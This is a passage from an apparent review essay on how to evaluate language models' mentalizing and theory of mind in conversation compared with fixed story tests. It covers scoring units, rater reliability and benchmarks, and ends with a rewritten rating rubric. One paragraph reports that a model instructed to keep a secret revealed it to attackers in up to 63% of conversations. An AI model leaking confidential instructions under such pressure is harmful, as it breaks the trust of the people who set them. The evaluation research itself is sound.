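Experiments have also found overconfidence in language models, mostly older ones. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let them reconsider after advice from a supposed second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but 13.1% when it could see it. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed it.

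This could help explain why MentalLoom's models sounded more certain after a conversation than when they got only the final request, even if they weren't trying to please the user. But Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice too much weight. A model that sticks too firmly to an unchallenged answer can therefore still abandon it too quickly when someone objects.

None of these experiments used an episode like Sarah's, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell. They show that all three explanations are plausible, but not how often each one accounts for a decisive reply about a friend.

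### Two replies about Sarah

Suppose the user asks for the model's opinion on why Sarah's voice was flat and says they need a clear answer. One model replies, "My best guess is that she felt awkward praising you in front of everyone, but one flat sentence isn't much to go on. If she sounds just as flat when you're alone together, I'd doubt that explanation."

Another replies, "She's envious. People who are happy for you don't sound like that, so I'd stop sharing good news with her."

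| Condition set by Yuan and colleagues | Best guess | Asserted motive |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges unresolved uncertainty | Yes | No |
| Avoids a single interpretation | Arguably not | No |
| Avoids advice that presupposes an interpretation | Yes | No |

A reply has to meet every condition, so a strict rater could fail both replies, while a rater who checked only for a clear answer would pass both. Neither rater could tell a developer which model gives better advice about friends. Worse, the strict rater would pass "I can't know what she was thinking", which helps the user less than the best guess does.

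A good criterion has to separate the two replies, and a hedge isn't enough to tell them apart. "She's probably envious, so I'd stop sharing good news with her" contains one, but the advice makes sense only if Sarah is envious. Following it would also keep the user from finding out if she isn't, because they would never see how Sarah reacts to good news in private. The best guess includes how weak the evidence is and what observation would count against the explanation.

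A model could learn to attach a condition like that to every reply, so a rater should check whether it affects the model's later replies. For example, the user could report that Sarah repeated her praise in private, in the same flat voice. The condition was informative if the model then becomes less confident that an audience made her awkward, but only a more elaborate hedge if the model repeats its guess with the same confidence.

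## Which turn, which speaker and which text receives the score

A rater has to read at least two replies together to check whether a condition like that affects a model's later replies. Many evaluations instead score a single reply, a whole conversation, or a summary that the model writes at the end. Which of these is scored affects how easily a rater can mistake the user's contribution for the model's.

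In a longer conversation about Sarah, the model might first list five explanations, including envy. The user then mentions that Sarah also went quiet when she heard about a promotion last year, and asks whether she could be envious. The model replies, "She may be envious. Going quiet both times would fit that, but so would feeling awkward about praising people." Finally, the user asks for a summary, and the model writes that Sarah is probably either envious or awkward about praise, because something similar happened last year.

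| Unit | What the user supplied but the model may get credit for | What the unit hides |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence ("She may be envious") | The motive, and perhaps the hedge, since "may" echoes the user's "could" | The alternative in the next sentence |
| Turn (the whole reply) | The motive and the earlier incident | That the user asked about envy in particular |
| Question-and-answer pair | Little, because the rater can see the user's message | That the model had listed envy before the user mentioned it |
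| Whole dialogue | The memory of the promotion, which makes the discussion richer | Which ideas followed a prompt, and how the replies changed |
| Summary written afterwards | The same memory, now in the model's words | Who contributed what, and any poor replies along the way |

The question-and-answer pair lets the rater see the request, but here it causes the opposite error, because someone who reads only that exchange will think that envy was the user's idea. The whole dialogue contains the missing history, but a single score for it can't record who contributed which part.

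Raters can avoid some of these errors by reading more than they score, as some coders of the attachment interview do.

### The last reply or the whole conversation

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians set the criteria for each one. Judge models read the whole conversation but score only the last reply. The researchers argue that something the model wrote earlier and then abandoned doesn't help the user.

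Whether the score covers the last reply or the whole conversation can change how bad a failure looks. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one step the clinicians had specified for getting the user to help. Of those conversations, 18% had no route to human help in the last reply, but 5.5% had none anywhere in the conversation.

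Rein and colleagues also tried crediting models for criteria they had met at any turn. This credited models with another 13.5% of the criteria, and the judges' agreement with clinicians fell from 0.810 to 0.612. The drop is weaker evidence for scoring the last reply than it seems, because the clinicians had been told to grade the last reply, so judges who followed the same rule were bound to agree with them more.

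The right rule probably depends on the criterion's purpose. A model has good reason to repeat a helpline number, because a person in crisis may not scroll up to find it. A user who has just read five explanations of Sarah's voice doesn't need another.

The clinicians couldn't score individual turns consistently. Their agreement was about 0.03, compared with 0.64 on final replies. Scoring every reply separately and adding up the results is therefore not a reliable way to avoid choosing which turn to score.

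Other researchers have had more success scoring one reply at a time. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users with conditions such as depression or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. One judge model scored each reply for risks such as encouraging dependence, seeing only the reply and the user message just before it. Another judge scored each conversation as a whole. A conversation's average reply score correlated at 0.87 with its overall score, so scoring individual replies is good enough for ranking conversations by risk.

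An average score is less useful for finding out what went wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each user message and reply as a pair misses how earlier context changes a reply's meaning. Risk also rose as the conversations went on, and an average hides this. On their scale from 1 to 10, a chatbot that scores 1, 1, 1 and 9 has the same average as one that scores 3 every time.

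Older work on voice assistants found a similar gap. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), combined scores for individual turns predicted people's ratings of whole dialogues with an accuracy (F1) of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Adding information about the dialogue as a whole raised this to 0.81.

Larger units don't always produce better agreement, though, because agreement also depends on what raters are scoring. For *BaatCheet* (2026), a collection of translated dialogues in Indian languages, human and model judges agreed most about the accuracy of single utterances, and less about qualities of the whole dialogue such as informality. This may be because a judge can check a translated line against the original, whereas a clinician scoring an early reply to someone in crisis has no original to compare it with.

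### Dividing the credit between speakers

Even a rater who reads everything may struggle to say who deserves the credit. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from an AI system. To detect such cases, the paper introduces CoTrace, software that traces the requirements of a finished piece of work back to the utterances that set them. Ten people who saw this analysis of their own collaborations changed their view of what they and the AI had contributed, which suggests that even participants in a conversation can misjudge who did what.

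The reverse can happen in the conversation about Sarah. The model writes the whole summary, but the user supplies the best evidence in it, last year's promotion. A rater could credit the model with weighing that evidence but not with finding it.

A researcher can measure how much each speaker contributes to a score by varying both speakers. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* with three models that listen and speak at the same time. They paired each model with itself and with the other two, recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations and scored both sides. They then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the model, its partner and the combination of the two. These three sources correspond to an author's general tendency, the effect of the request and the author's particular reaction to that request.

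Even measures that sound alike gave sharply different results. The model accounted for 74% of the variation in how often it cut in when its partner paused mid-turn, while the partner accounted for 65% of the variation in how often the model took over after the partner had finished. A rater could therefore correctly treat the first measure as a sign of an eager speaker, but would be largely wrong to treat the second that way.

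Some scores did depend mainly on one speaker. When a model was assigned a role, such as doctor or patient, the model itself accounted for 78% of how well it kept to that role with a cooperative partner, and 96% with a partner who kept changing the subject. But a model called Raon, which was instructed never to reveal a secret, revealed it in 39% of conversations with one attacker and 63% with another. Someone who tested Raon against only one attacker could not have known how much the result depended on which attacker they chose.

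None of these measures concerns mentalizing, and the percentages are rough because they come from only three models. Still, they are evidence against treating every score from a conversation as a joint product, or every score as the model's own. Nobody has yet shown which kind of score the criterion "considers more than one explanation" produces, and it can't be inferred from the wording.

Kim and colleagues also found that one score per dialogue can combine two kinds of failure, reaching no decision and reaching a wrong one. In one task, each model knew reasons to rule out some of five options, and the pair had to pool what they knew to find the right one. For the model MiniCPM-o, 41% of conversations ended in a decision and 40% of those decisions were correct, so the overall success rate was about one in six, which is worse than guessing. But in most of the failures the pair never decided,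 so the overall score is a poor guide to how well the model reasons when it does decide.

### Why 200 replies may count as 30

Scoring each turn of a dialogue separately produces more scores, which can make a study look more precise than it is. A model that hedges in its first reply will probably hedge in its second, because the user and the event under discussion are the same and its first reply is part of the text it responds to. The second score therefore adds less information than a score from a new conversation would.

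For example, suppose a researcher scores 20 replies in each of ten dialogues, and 30% of the variation in scores comes from differences between dialogues. The 200 scores are then worth

200 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 30

independent ones when the researcher estimates the average. The margin of error is about 2.6 times as wide as it would be for 200 independent scores. Doubling the length of every dialogue would raise the effective number only from 30 to about 31, but doubling the number of dialogues would raise it to 60.

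Turns in a conversation often resemble the ones before them, so treating them as independent can make a chance pattern look like a finding. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) gives an example with 200 turns and a correlation of 0.15 between a measure and a label. If the turns were independent, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance only 3.4% of the time, below the usual 5% limit. Once the calculation allows for the resemblance between successive turns, the 200 turns count as about 117 independent ones, and the probability rises to 11%.

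Schessl then tested this on 202 real conversations between people and chatbots. Of 65 associations that were significant in a standard test on individual turns, only 35 remained significant when the analysis treated whole conversations as the independent units. One user supplied 79% of the data, so the exact proportion may not apply elsewhere. On three public collections of human conversations, 52 of 53 findings remained significant in the same analysis. Each collection had at least a thousand conversations, and its labels hardly carried over from one utterance to the next.

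Mentalizing scores may be more like the labels in a fourth collection, of counselling demonstrations, where clients' talk for or against change did tend to persist. Schessl estimated the uncertainty of 24 correlations by resampling single utterances, then again by resampling whole recordings. Resampling whole recordings typically made the margins of error 1.7 times as wide, and the number of correlations clearly different from zero fell from 22 to 17.

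One remedy is to calculate a single figure for each conversation. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) uses the share of the user's messages that treat the assistant as having a mind. Its statistical tests also allow for similarities between conversations based on the same scenario.

The same point applies to MentalLoom, whose 14,496 planned conversations reuse 604 episodes. But dependence between turns can also make a comparison more precise. When Fong and colleagues compare a model's first and last replies about the same episode, the episode's peculiarities affect both replies, so analyzing them as a pair cancels out much of that variation.

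### Fifty interviews and a profile of each

Summarizing each dialogue in one text avoids the problem of dependent turns but leaves out most of the dialogue. Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues (2026) used such summaries to study mentalizing in *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4.1 play a therapist and interview 15 people, in 50 dialogues based on 20 short stories. Most interviews had nine or ten question-and-answer exchanges. At the end of each one, the model wrote a profile of how the person had mentalized.

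Five psychiatrists with training in mentalization-based treatment read each dialogue and its profile. Three of them were also authors of the study. They rated the profile from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, such as how it distinguished self from other, and gave two scores for each:

- evaluative coherence, or whether the profile matched the psychiatrist's own reading of the dialogue
- argumentative coherence, or whether the model's arguments were logical and well grounded

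The average scores for evaluative coherence ranged from 3.63 to 3.98, with the lowest for connecting a person's inner states with outside events. Epifani and colleagues conclude that the model can reproduce the linguistic form of mentalizing, but explicitly don't claim that it mentalizes as people do.

Scores on the two criteria were strongly correlated across the 50 dialogues, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.97 depending on the dimension. Epifani and colleagues offer several reasons: the criteria overlap in meaning, the same psychiatrists scored both at the same time, and averaging over raters removes some of the differences. Because the second score added little to the first, a study that reported both as separate strengths of the model would be counting nearly the same judgement twice.

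As a check, the researchers also paired some dialogues with profiles from other interviews, and the psychiatrists gave these pairs only 1s and 2s. This is good evidence that the raters compared the profile with the dialogue, and that fluent psychological language wasn't enough to earn a high score. But mismatched profiles are easy to detect because they may describe things the person never said. The check doesn't establish that the psychiatrists could distinguish an excellent profile from an adequate one.

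The check also helps explain the high correlations. Moving a profile to another dialogue doesn't change its internal logic, so its score should have stayed the same on a criterion that measured only logic. But the moved profiles apparently scored low on both criteria, which suggests that the psychiatrists judged the arguments largely by whether they fitted the person.

### What the profile leaves out

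Epifani and colleagues describe the complete dialogue as their unit of analysis. The psychiatrists read all of it, but they scored the profile it produced. Criteria for fixed texts suit the profile well because it is close to a static narrative, but a high score for the profile doesn't apply to the conversation.

For example, the model might ask an interviewee, "Do you think he was ashamed?" If the person says yes, the profile could accurately report that they recognized the character's shame. It would get a good score even though the model had supplied the idea, as Ms. A.'s therapist did when he suggested a fear of dependence. The profile could also score well if the model had failed to notice that the person was upset or had asked a confusing question, as long as the person gave enough good answers elsewhere.

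A score can also give the model too much credit. A thoughtful interviewee gives the model more to work with, so a good profile may be partly that person's achievement. The researchers note that the profiles depend on the quality of what people said, which they didn't measure separately.

They accept that final profiles can't show how the model handles a long exchange or how its coherence varies from turn to turn. They also acknowledge that the 50 dialogues aren't fully independent, because the same people and stories recur.

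### Five raters or one

The meaning of a reliability figure depends on whether it describes one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. The preprint of Epifani and colleagues' study, *The Linguistic Architecture of Reflective Thought* (2025), reported intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 as the reliability of a single rater. The abstract they submitted to the journal used the same label. The published paper reports the same range as the reliability of the average of the five psychiatrists' scores.

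Averages are more reliable because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula also works for repeated runs of a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each of their simulated conversations three times and reported a reliability of 0.75 for one run and 0.90 for the average of three. The formula gives the same value for three runs: 3 × 0.75 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.90.

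Working backwards from an average of five raters, R, one rater's reliability is R / (5 − 4R). For the published range, this gives

0.60 / (5 − 4 × 0.60) ≈ 0.23 and 0.84 / (5 − 4 × 0.84) ≈ 0.51

If the published label is correct, a single psychiatrist's scores are far less reliable than the preprint implied. On the weakest dimension, only about a quarter of the variation in one psychiatrist's scores would reflect differences between profiles that the other psychiatrists also saw, even after adjusting for how strict each psychiatrist was. A team that relied on the preprint might reasonably have decided that one rater was enough.

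As with the chemistry criterion that nearly every student met, a low reliability figure here doesn't necessarily mean that the raters disagreed much, because about three quarters of all the ratings were 4 or 5. The most extreme case is argumentative coherence on the dimension about explicit and implicit mentalizing, where the reliability of the five-rater average was only 0.24 but the profiles' average scores hardly differed.

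Averaging also makes the profiles look much more uniform. For the self and other dimension, the mean is 3.92 in both versions of the paper, but the standard deviation is 0.66 in the preprint and 0.29 in the published version, where the researchers averaged the five ratings of each dialogue before calculating the spread.

### The same judges on stories and conversations

If criteria for fixed texts work less well in conversation, the same judges might agree less when they score conversations. Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, found this drop in agreement. They started with personality questionnaires from 290 people. One language model turned each person's results into a character description, and another used the description to write a first-person life story of about 8,000 words in 24 sections. The researchers also had transcripts of three-minute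 conversations between the real people.

Judge models scored stories and conversations from 1 to 5 on ten features, including warmth, humour, dominance and vulnerability. The two judges that agreed most, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average intraclass correlation of 0.76 on the stories and 0.57 on the conversations.

Conversation alone can't explain the difference. Models wrote the stories, while people spoke in the conversations, and the models' prose was much more regular, with far less variation in sentence length. A life story also calls for reflection on feelings and turning points, which may never come up in a short cooperative chat. Wigler and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of coding short conversations.

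The judges also scored the stories one section at a time, but scored a speaker's part in a conversation as a whole. These units are closer in length than they first appear, because a story section averaged 333 words and each speaker in a three-minute conversation would say about 225, at an ordinary 150 words a minute. But a person's story scores drew on 24 sections, while their conversation scores drew on as few as three conversations.

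Despite these differences, the scores from the two formats were related. For the 248 people with at least three conversations, Wigler and colleagues compared each feature in the model-written story with the same feature in the person's own speech. All ten correlations were positive, and the researchers count all but humour as significant. Only five meet the stricter threshold they set to account for running ten tests.

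A person's story and conversation scores were related, so the scores still reflected something about the person even though the author, length and unit of scoring had changed. This counts against the most pessimistic view, that criteria lose all their meaning when raters move from a fixed text to a conversation.

The correlations were weak, averaging 0.18. Even the strongest, 0.27 for vulnerability, means that one score accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation may not come from personality, because the model that wrote the character descriptions also received biographical facts from the conversation transcripts. A painful event that someone mentioned in conversation could have made their story sound more vulnerable too.

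The result is also least encouraging for mentalizing. None of the ten features measures it directly. When judge models estimated people's questionnaire scores from the stories, they did worst on a trait called cognitive responsiveness, with a correlation of 0.31, compared with an average of 0.75 for the six main personality traits. Wigler and colleagues link the low correlation to the trait's focus on mentalizing in interaction, which people have little opportunity to show in an autobiography.

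## Whether scores on fixed stories predict conduct in conversation

Wigler and colleagues compared story and conversation scores for people. Fixed stories remain useful for testing language models, despite their differences from conversation, if a model that scores well on them also acts well with a partner.

Researchers have made this comparison most directly for *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel. Theory of mind overlaps heavily with mentalizing, but its tests tend to focus on questions about beliefs, which have right answers.

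### From observer to participant

The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version in which Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the table, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved the sandwich. Most tests for language models have the same format: a short story, a question and a few options. The score is the share of questions the model gets right.

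In a conversation about Sarah's praise, the model has to understand both Sarah and the user. It only reads about Sarah, much as it reads about Sally, but the user reacts to each reply. A story test can show whether a model works out what Sarah might be feeling, but not whether it notices that the user misunderstood its last reply or wants comfort instead of a list. A conversation also usually allows several good replies, each of which would lead the user to say something different next.

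### The mouldy crisps

Part of the gap between tests and conduct appears even without a conversation. For *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues collected 1,147 two-sentence stories written by language models and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%.

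| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing can't explain a score of 15%. GPT-4o seems to have judged Mary by what the reader knows, although it had correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould. Hu and colleagues suggest an explanation that would apply here. People expect writers to mention only what matters, so every detail in a written story seems relevant, and a model trained to be cooperative may give the mould too much weight. But human readers answered the three questions more consistently than the models did, so the wording alone doesn't explain the errors.

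When the prompt included a reminder, consisting of the question about awareness and the model's own answer to it, GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. The reminder works like an earlier turn in a conversation, so even on fixed stories a score can depend on what the model has just been asked. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score only to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

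GPT-5 is the newest model in these results. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test in October 2026, but only on three fairly small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness but 28.9% on behaviour, which rose to 63.2% with a reminder. Showing the model a similar question with the correct answer raised its behaviour score to 66% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14%, so improving one use of a mental state can worsen another use.

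*DialToM* (2026) gives more reason to think that newer models can close the gap. Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues used real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion. Most of the 14 models scored 80% or more at identifying a speaker's mental state from the dialogue. When the models received only a description of the mental states and had to pick the continuation that fitted it from four options, most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83%. The human checkers disagreed so often about the continuations that the researchers kept only 54.3% of those questions, though a domain expert answered all 20 sampled questions correctly. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap in those models is unknown.

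### Predicting a move and making one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who notices this should play paper every time.

Riemer and colleagues measured *regret*, the difference between the points a player could have won and the points it did win:

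regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds

A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Choosing at random earns an average of 0, so its regret is 1. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, Llama-2 70B Chat was right 92.1% of the time, but its regret as a player was 0.857. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.119. Mixtral had a lower regret, 0.542, but a simple program that learned from the results of its moves reached 0.083.

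Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap". We expect people who can predict a partner's move to use the prediction, so we can learn something about how they will act by testing their predictions. Riemer and colleagues argue that language models don't reason consistently enough to justify that assumption, and that most existing benchmarks are therefore broken.

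It is fair to call the test "broken" when a developer uses it to decide whether a model is ready to deal with people, but the word is too strong when the test is used only to find out whether a model can infer beliefs. The evidence from the game is also old and narrow. The models date from around 2023, Llama-3 did better, and playing against an opponent who always chooses rock doesn't test whether a model considers someone's feelings.

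### Better at stories, no better with people

The most direct test of the link with conversation comes from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They took four methods that other researchers had developed to raise scores on stories, applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked whether the models also did better in conversation. The methods were:

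- a "foresee and reflect" prompt, which tells the model to anticipate what the user will need next
- a perspective-taking prompt, which tells it to work out what the user knows, wants and lacks before it answers
- fine-tuning, or further training, on stories with correct answers
- reinforcement learning on similar stories, which they could apply only to Llama

For the two training methods, the researchers made the stories first-person by replacing a character's name with "I". One training question reads, "In which room does I think that Liam will search" for a letter opener. Even with this change, the model is still answering a question about a finished story.

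The conversations covered nine tasks. In five, a user and the model worked on questions in mathematics (at three levels), physics or moral reasoning, and the score was the share of correct final answers. Document editing was scored by overlap with a reference text, and coding by whether programs passed their tests. The last two tasks, mental-health counselling and emotional support, were rated on seven qualities such as listening, empathy and safety.

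None of the prompting methods produced a statistically significant improvement on the first seven tasks. GPT-4o averaged 83.2% on the five question-answering subjects without them and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. Llama's average fell with every method, by up to 1.8 points. But in counselling, each method raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58.

Story scores were poor predictors of the other results for three versions of Llama. ToMi is a collection of stories modeled on the Sally-Anne test, and the last column shows how often participants in a separate study ranked each version's reply first.

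| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | ToMi stories | Question answering | Emotional support | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.5% | 71.4% | 7.45 | 19.2% |
| Perspective-taking prompt | 58.0% | 69.9% | 7.53 | 23.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 70.8% | 7.39 | 11.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the story score by 20 points on a test not used in training, but slightly lowered the rating for emotional support. The perspective-taking prompt lowered the story score and raised the emotional support rating, although it raised Llama's score on a harder set of stories from 33.5% to 37.5%. Without either change, GPT-4o beat Llama by about 14 and 16 points on the two story tests, but its ratings for counselling and emotional support were no higher.

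For the separate study, Gong and colleagues recruited 100 people, 50 for each model. Each person chose a topic, such as a breakup, trouble at work or poor sleep, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round they ranked unlabelled replies from all the versions, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. The average ranks were almost equal, from 2.43 to 2.56 for the four versions of GPT-4o. Agreement between participants, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting agreement of 0.10, so a strong shared preference is unlikely. Some participants liked sympathy before advice, while others found it long-winded and preferred a short list of things to do.

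This is good evidence that a higher score on stories doesn't guarantee better conversations, but it doesn't show why. Results on coding tasks depend mostly on coding skill, so even a real improvement in understanding users might hardly change them. The foresee-and-reflect prompt also includes an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise empathy ratings without improving the model's grasp of what the user thinks.

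In the ranking study, each round continued from the favourite reply, whichever version had written it. By the third round, a version might be following up on two replies written by other versions. The participants were therefore comparing single replies to a shared history, and their rankings could reflect little of how well a version handles a whole conversation.

### Following a team's beliefs

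A dialogue can be hard to follow even for a model that doesn't take part in it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used transcripts of two people working together by voice. One looked for coloured boxes in a building while the other guided the search with a map that contained mistakes. After each utterance, three models recorded what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two students did the same from the transcripts, then again with video, and their second set of records served as the reference.

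One kind of error was the *unsupported belief*, an attribution that the reference version neither confirmed nor contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4 made between 1.19 and 1.62 of these per utterance, depending on the dialogue, while the students working without video made between 0.03 and 0.37. But the students contradicted the reference version about as often as some of the models did, so part of the difficulty comes from not being able to see the building.

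Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's figures don't support their suggestion that models accumulate unsupported beliefs over time, a pattern that would matter for long conversations with chatbots. They report that these beliefs were most frequent in the two longest dialogues. Claude's total was highest there (305 and 303), but those dialogues also had more utterances to get wrong. Per utterance, Claude and o3-mini did worst in the second-shortest dialogue, and only Gemma had its highest rate in one of the two longest. A statistical test also showed no meaningful effect of an utterance's position on the number of errors.

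The error counts are rough. Each model judged its own records against the reference version, and Claude judged the students'. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, 88% of the errors o3-mini had flagged were real, but only 52% of those Claude had flagged in the students' records were. The study used only six dialogues, so it is best read as evidence that models attribute beliefs too freely when they can't see what is going on. It can't show how they would act as the director or the searcher.

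### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests still have large practical advantages, and dialogue researchers have relied on them for years. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, reviewed 20 papers on chat systems. In what they call *static* evaluation, a system adds one reply to an excerpt from a human conversation, and a person who never talks to the system rates the reply. In *interactive* evaluation, the rater talks with the system and scores it at the end. Sixteen of the papers used static evaluation and two used interactive evaluation, which takes more time and effort.

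Identical inputs also make comparisons more precise. Suppose the choice of partner shifts a conversation's score by a standard deviation of 1 point, and two models each have 50 conversations with different partners. Even if nothing else varied, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be

√(1²/50 + 1²/50) = 0.2

That is as large as the improvement Gong and colleagues found in GPT-4o's counselling, so an improvement of that size would be easy to miss. If both models reply to the same 50 excerpts, the general effect of each excerpt cancels out when their scores are compared.

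Researchers can also rerun a fixed test on each new model and investigate when results disagree. Gu and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B at 88.1% for awareness, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement, whereas Saxena and colleagues got 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2% from the same stories. The prompts or the way each team extracted answers may explain the difference. Because the stories were the same, researchers could test these explanations by changing one factor at a time. If the scores had come from live conversations, differences between the model's conversation partners would be another possible explanation.

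Hu and colleagues want scientific tests to be simple and "pure", isolating the ability in question, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding other minds. In one story, Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A model that says Sam expects chocolate may have misunderstood transparency rather than belief. A conversation adds many more demands, such as remembering earlier turns and finding the right tone. They recommend control questions to check for such problems. They accept that a product that could harm its users may also need to succeed in complicated settings, so they disagree with Riemer and colleagues less than the word "broken" might suggest.

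Fixed tests have their own weakness, because developers can train models on the published items. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that are openly available and don't change. They also warn that a model can be right for the wrong reason. If Anne left her fork in the kitchen and somebody moved it to the bedroom, a model could predict that she'll look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept in kitchens.

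The static excerpts that Finch and Choi describe are also closer to conversation than a picture story is, because they include the turn the system has to answer. But the system writes only the last reply, so raters can't tell whether its replies fit together over a conversation. The excerpts may also contain earlier turns that the system's own replies would never have prompted.

### A poor task or a poor criterion

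A test can mislead because its task doesn't bring out the behaviour that matters, or because its criteria misjudge the behaviour it does bring out. Suppose a model lists five sensible explanations of Sarah's flat voice but later advises the user as if only envy were possible. Evaluators couldn't detect that from the list under any criteria, so they would need a different task. But if a rater marks a model down for giving the single best guess that the user asked for, the task is fine and the criterion needs to change.

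Most of the evidence here comes from tasks whose correct answers don't depend on a rater's judgment, such as predicting whether Mary will pay for the crisps or report them, or knowing that paper beats rock. A rater's failure to allow for the user's request therefore can't explain poor results on those tasks. None of the studies scores the same model with the same criterion on a story and in a conversation, as a test of the criterion would require. Wigler and colleagues come closer, but they compared model-written stories with human speech.

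Gong and colleagues' ratings for emotional support are the main exception, since they apply written criteria to conversation. The prompts raised GPT-4o's ratings, but participants did not consistently prefer the resulting replies. The criteria may reward something that users don't value, or the gain may have been too small for them to notice.

Criteria can also have flaws that testing in live conversation wouldn't fix. Finch and Choi found 21 differently named qualities in the papers they reviewed, and 11 of those qualities appeared in only one paper each. "Consistency" usually meant that a system didn't contradict itself, but in one paper it meant that a reply was fluent and grammatical.

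## How to rewrite and test criteria for a two-party exchange

Raters can avoid that confusion by stating exactly what earns a mark. In a conversation, they also have to state how the user's request affects the scoring. "Considers more than one explanation" is a good criterion to practise on because it is so vague.

### One criterion, rewritten

In its original form, which raters score from 0 to 2, the criterion mentions neither the request nor the earlier turns.

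Before reading the reply, a rater should record what the user has just asked for: several explanations, an open account of the behaviour, one explanation, or something that isn't about motives, such as help with a message to Sarah. The rater should also note any motive the user names, because a question like "Could she be envious?" supplies part of the answer. This order matters because a rater who has already seen a good one-sentence answer may too easily conclude that the user wanted one sentence.

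The rater then reads the whole conversation up to the reply but scores only the reply. A poor answer three turns earlier doesn't lower the reply's score, and the model doesn't have to repeat what it has already told the user. If the user has seen the five explanations and asks, "What do you make of it now?", the rater doesn't mark the reply down for leaving them out.

A model should get that credit for an explanation the user offered only if it gives a reason for or against it. It should get no credit for an explanation that later evidence has ruled out, so after Sarah's apology about the sick child, a model may reasonably drop envy as an explanation.

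When the user asks for one explanation, the rater should mark the criterion "not applicable", whether or not the model listed alternatives earlier. If models with an earlier list got full marks and models without one got "not applicable", replies to such requests could gain marks but never lose them.

With alternatives removed, the score can miss a reply that ignores the question or claims too much, so two further criteria cover those faults.

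| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| Request | Before reading the reply, record what the user asked for and any motive the user named |
| Alternatives | In this reply or earlier ones, the model has given at least two explanations that the evidence still allows. Not applicable if the latest request is for one explanation or isn't about motives |
| Fit | The reply gives what the user asked for, or explains plainly why it can't |
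| Support | Claims about the other person are as strong as the evidence allows and no stronger, and the advice doesn't depend on an unproven motive. Always applies |

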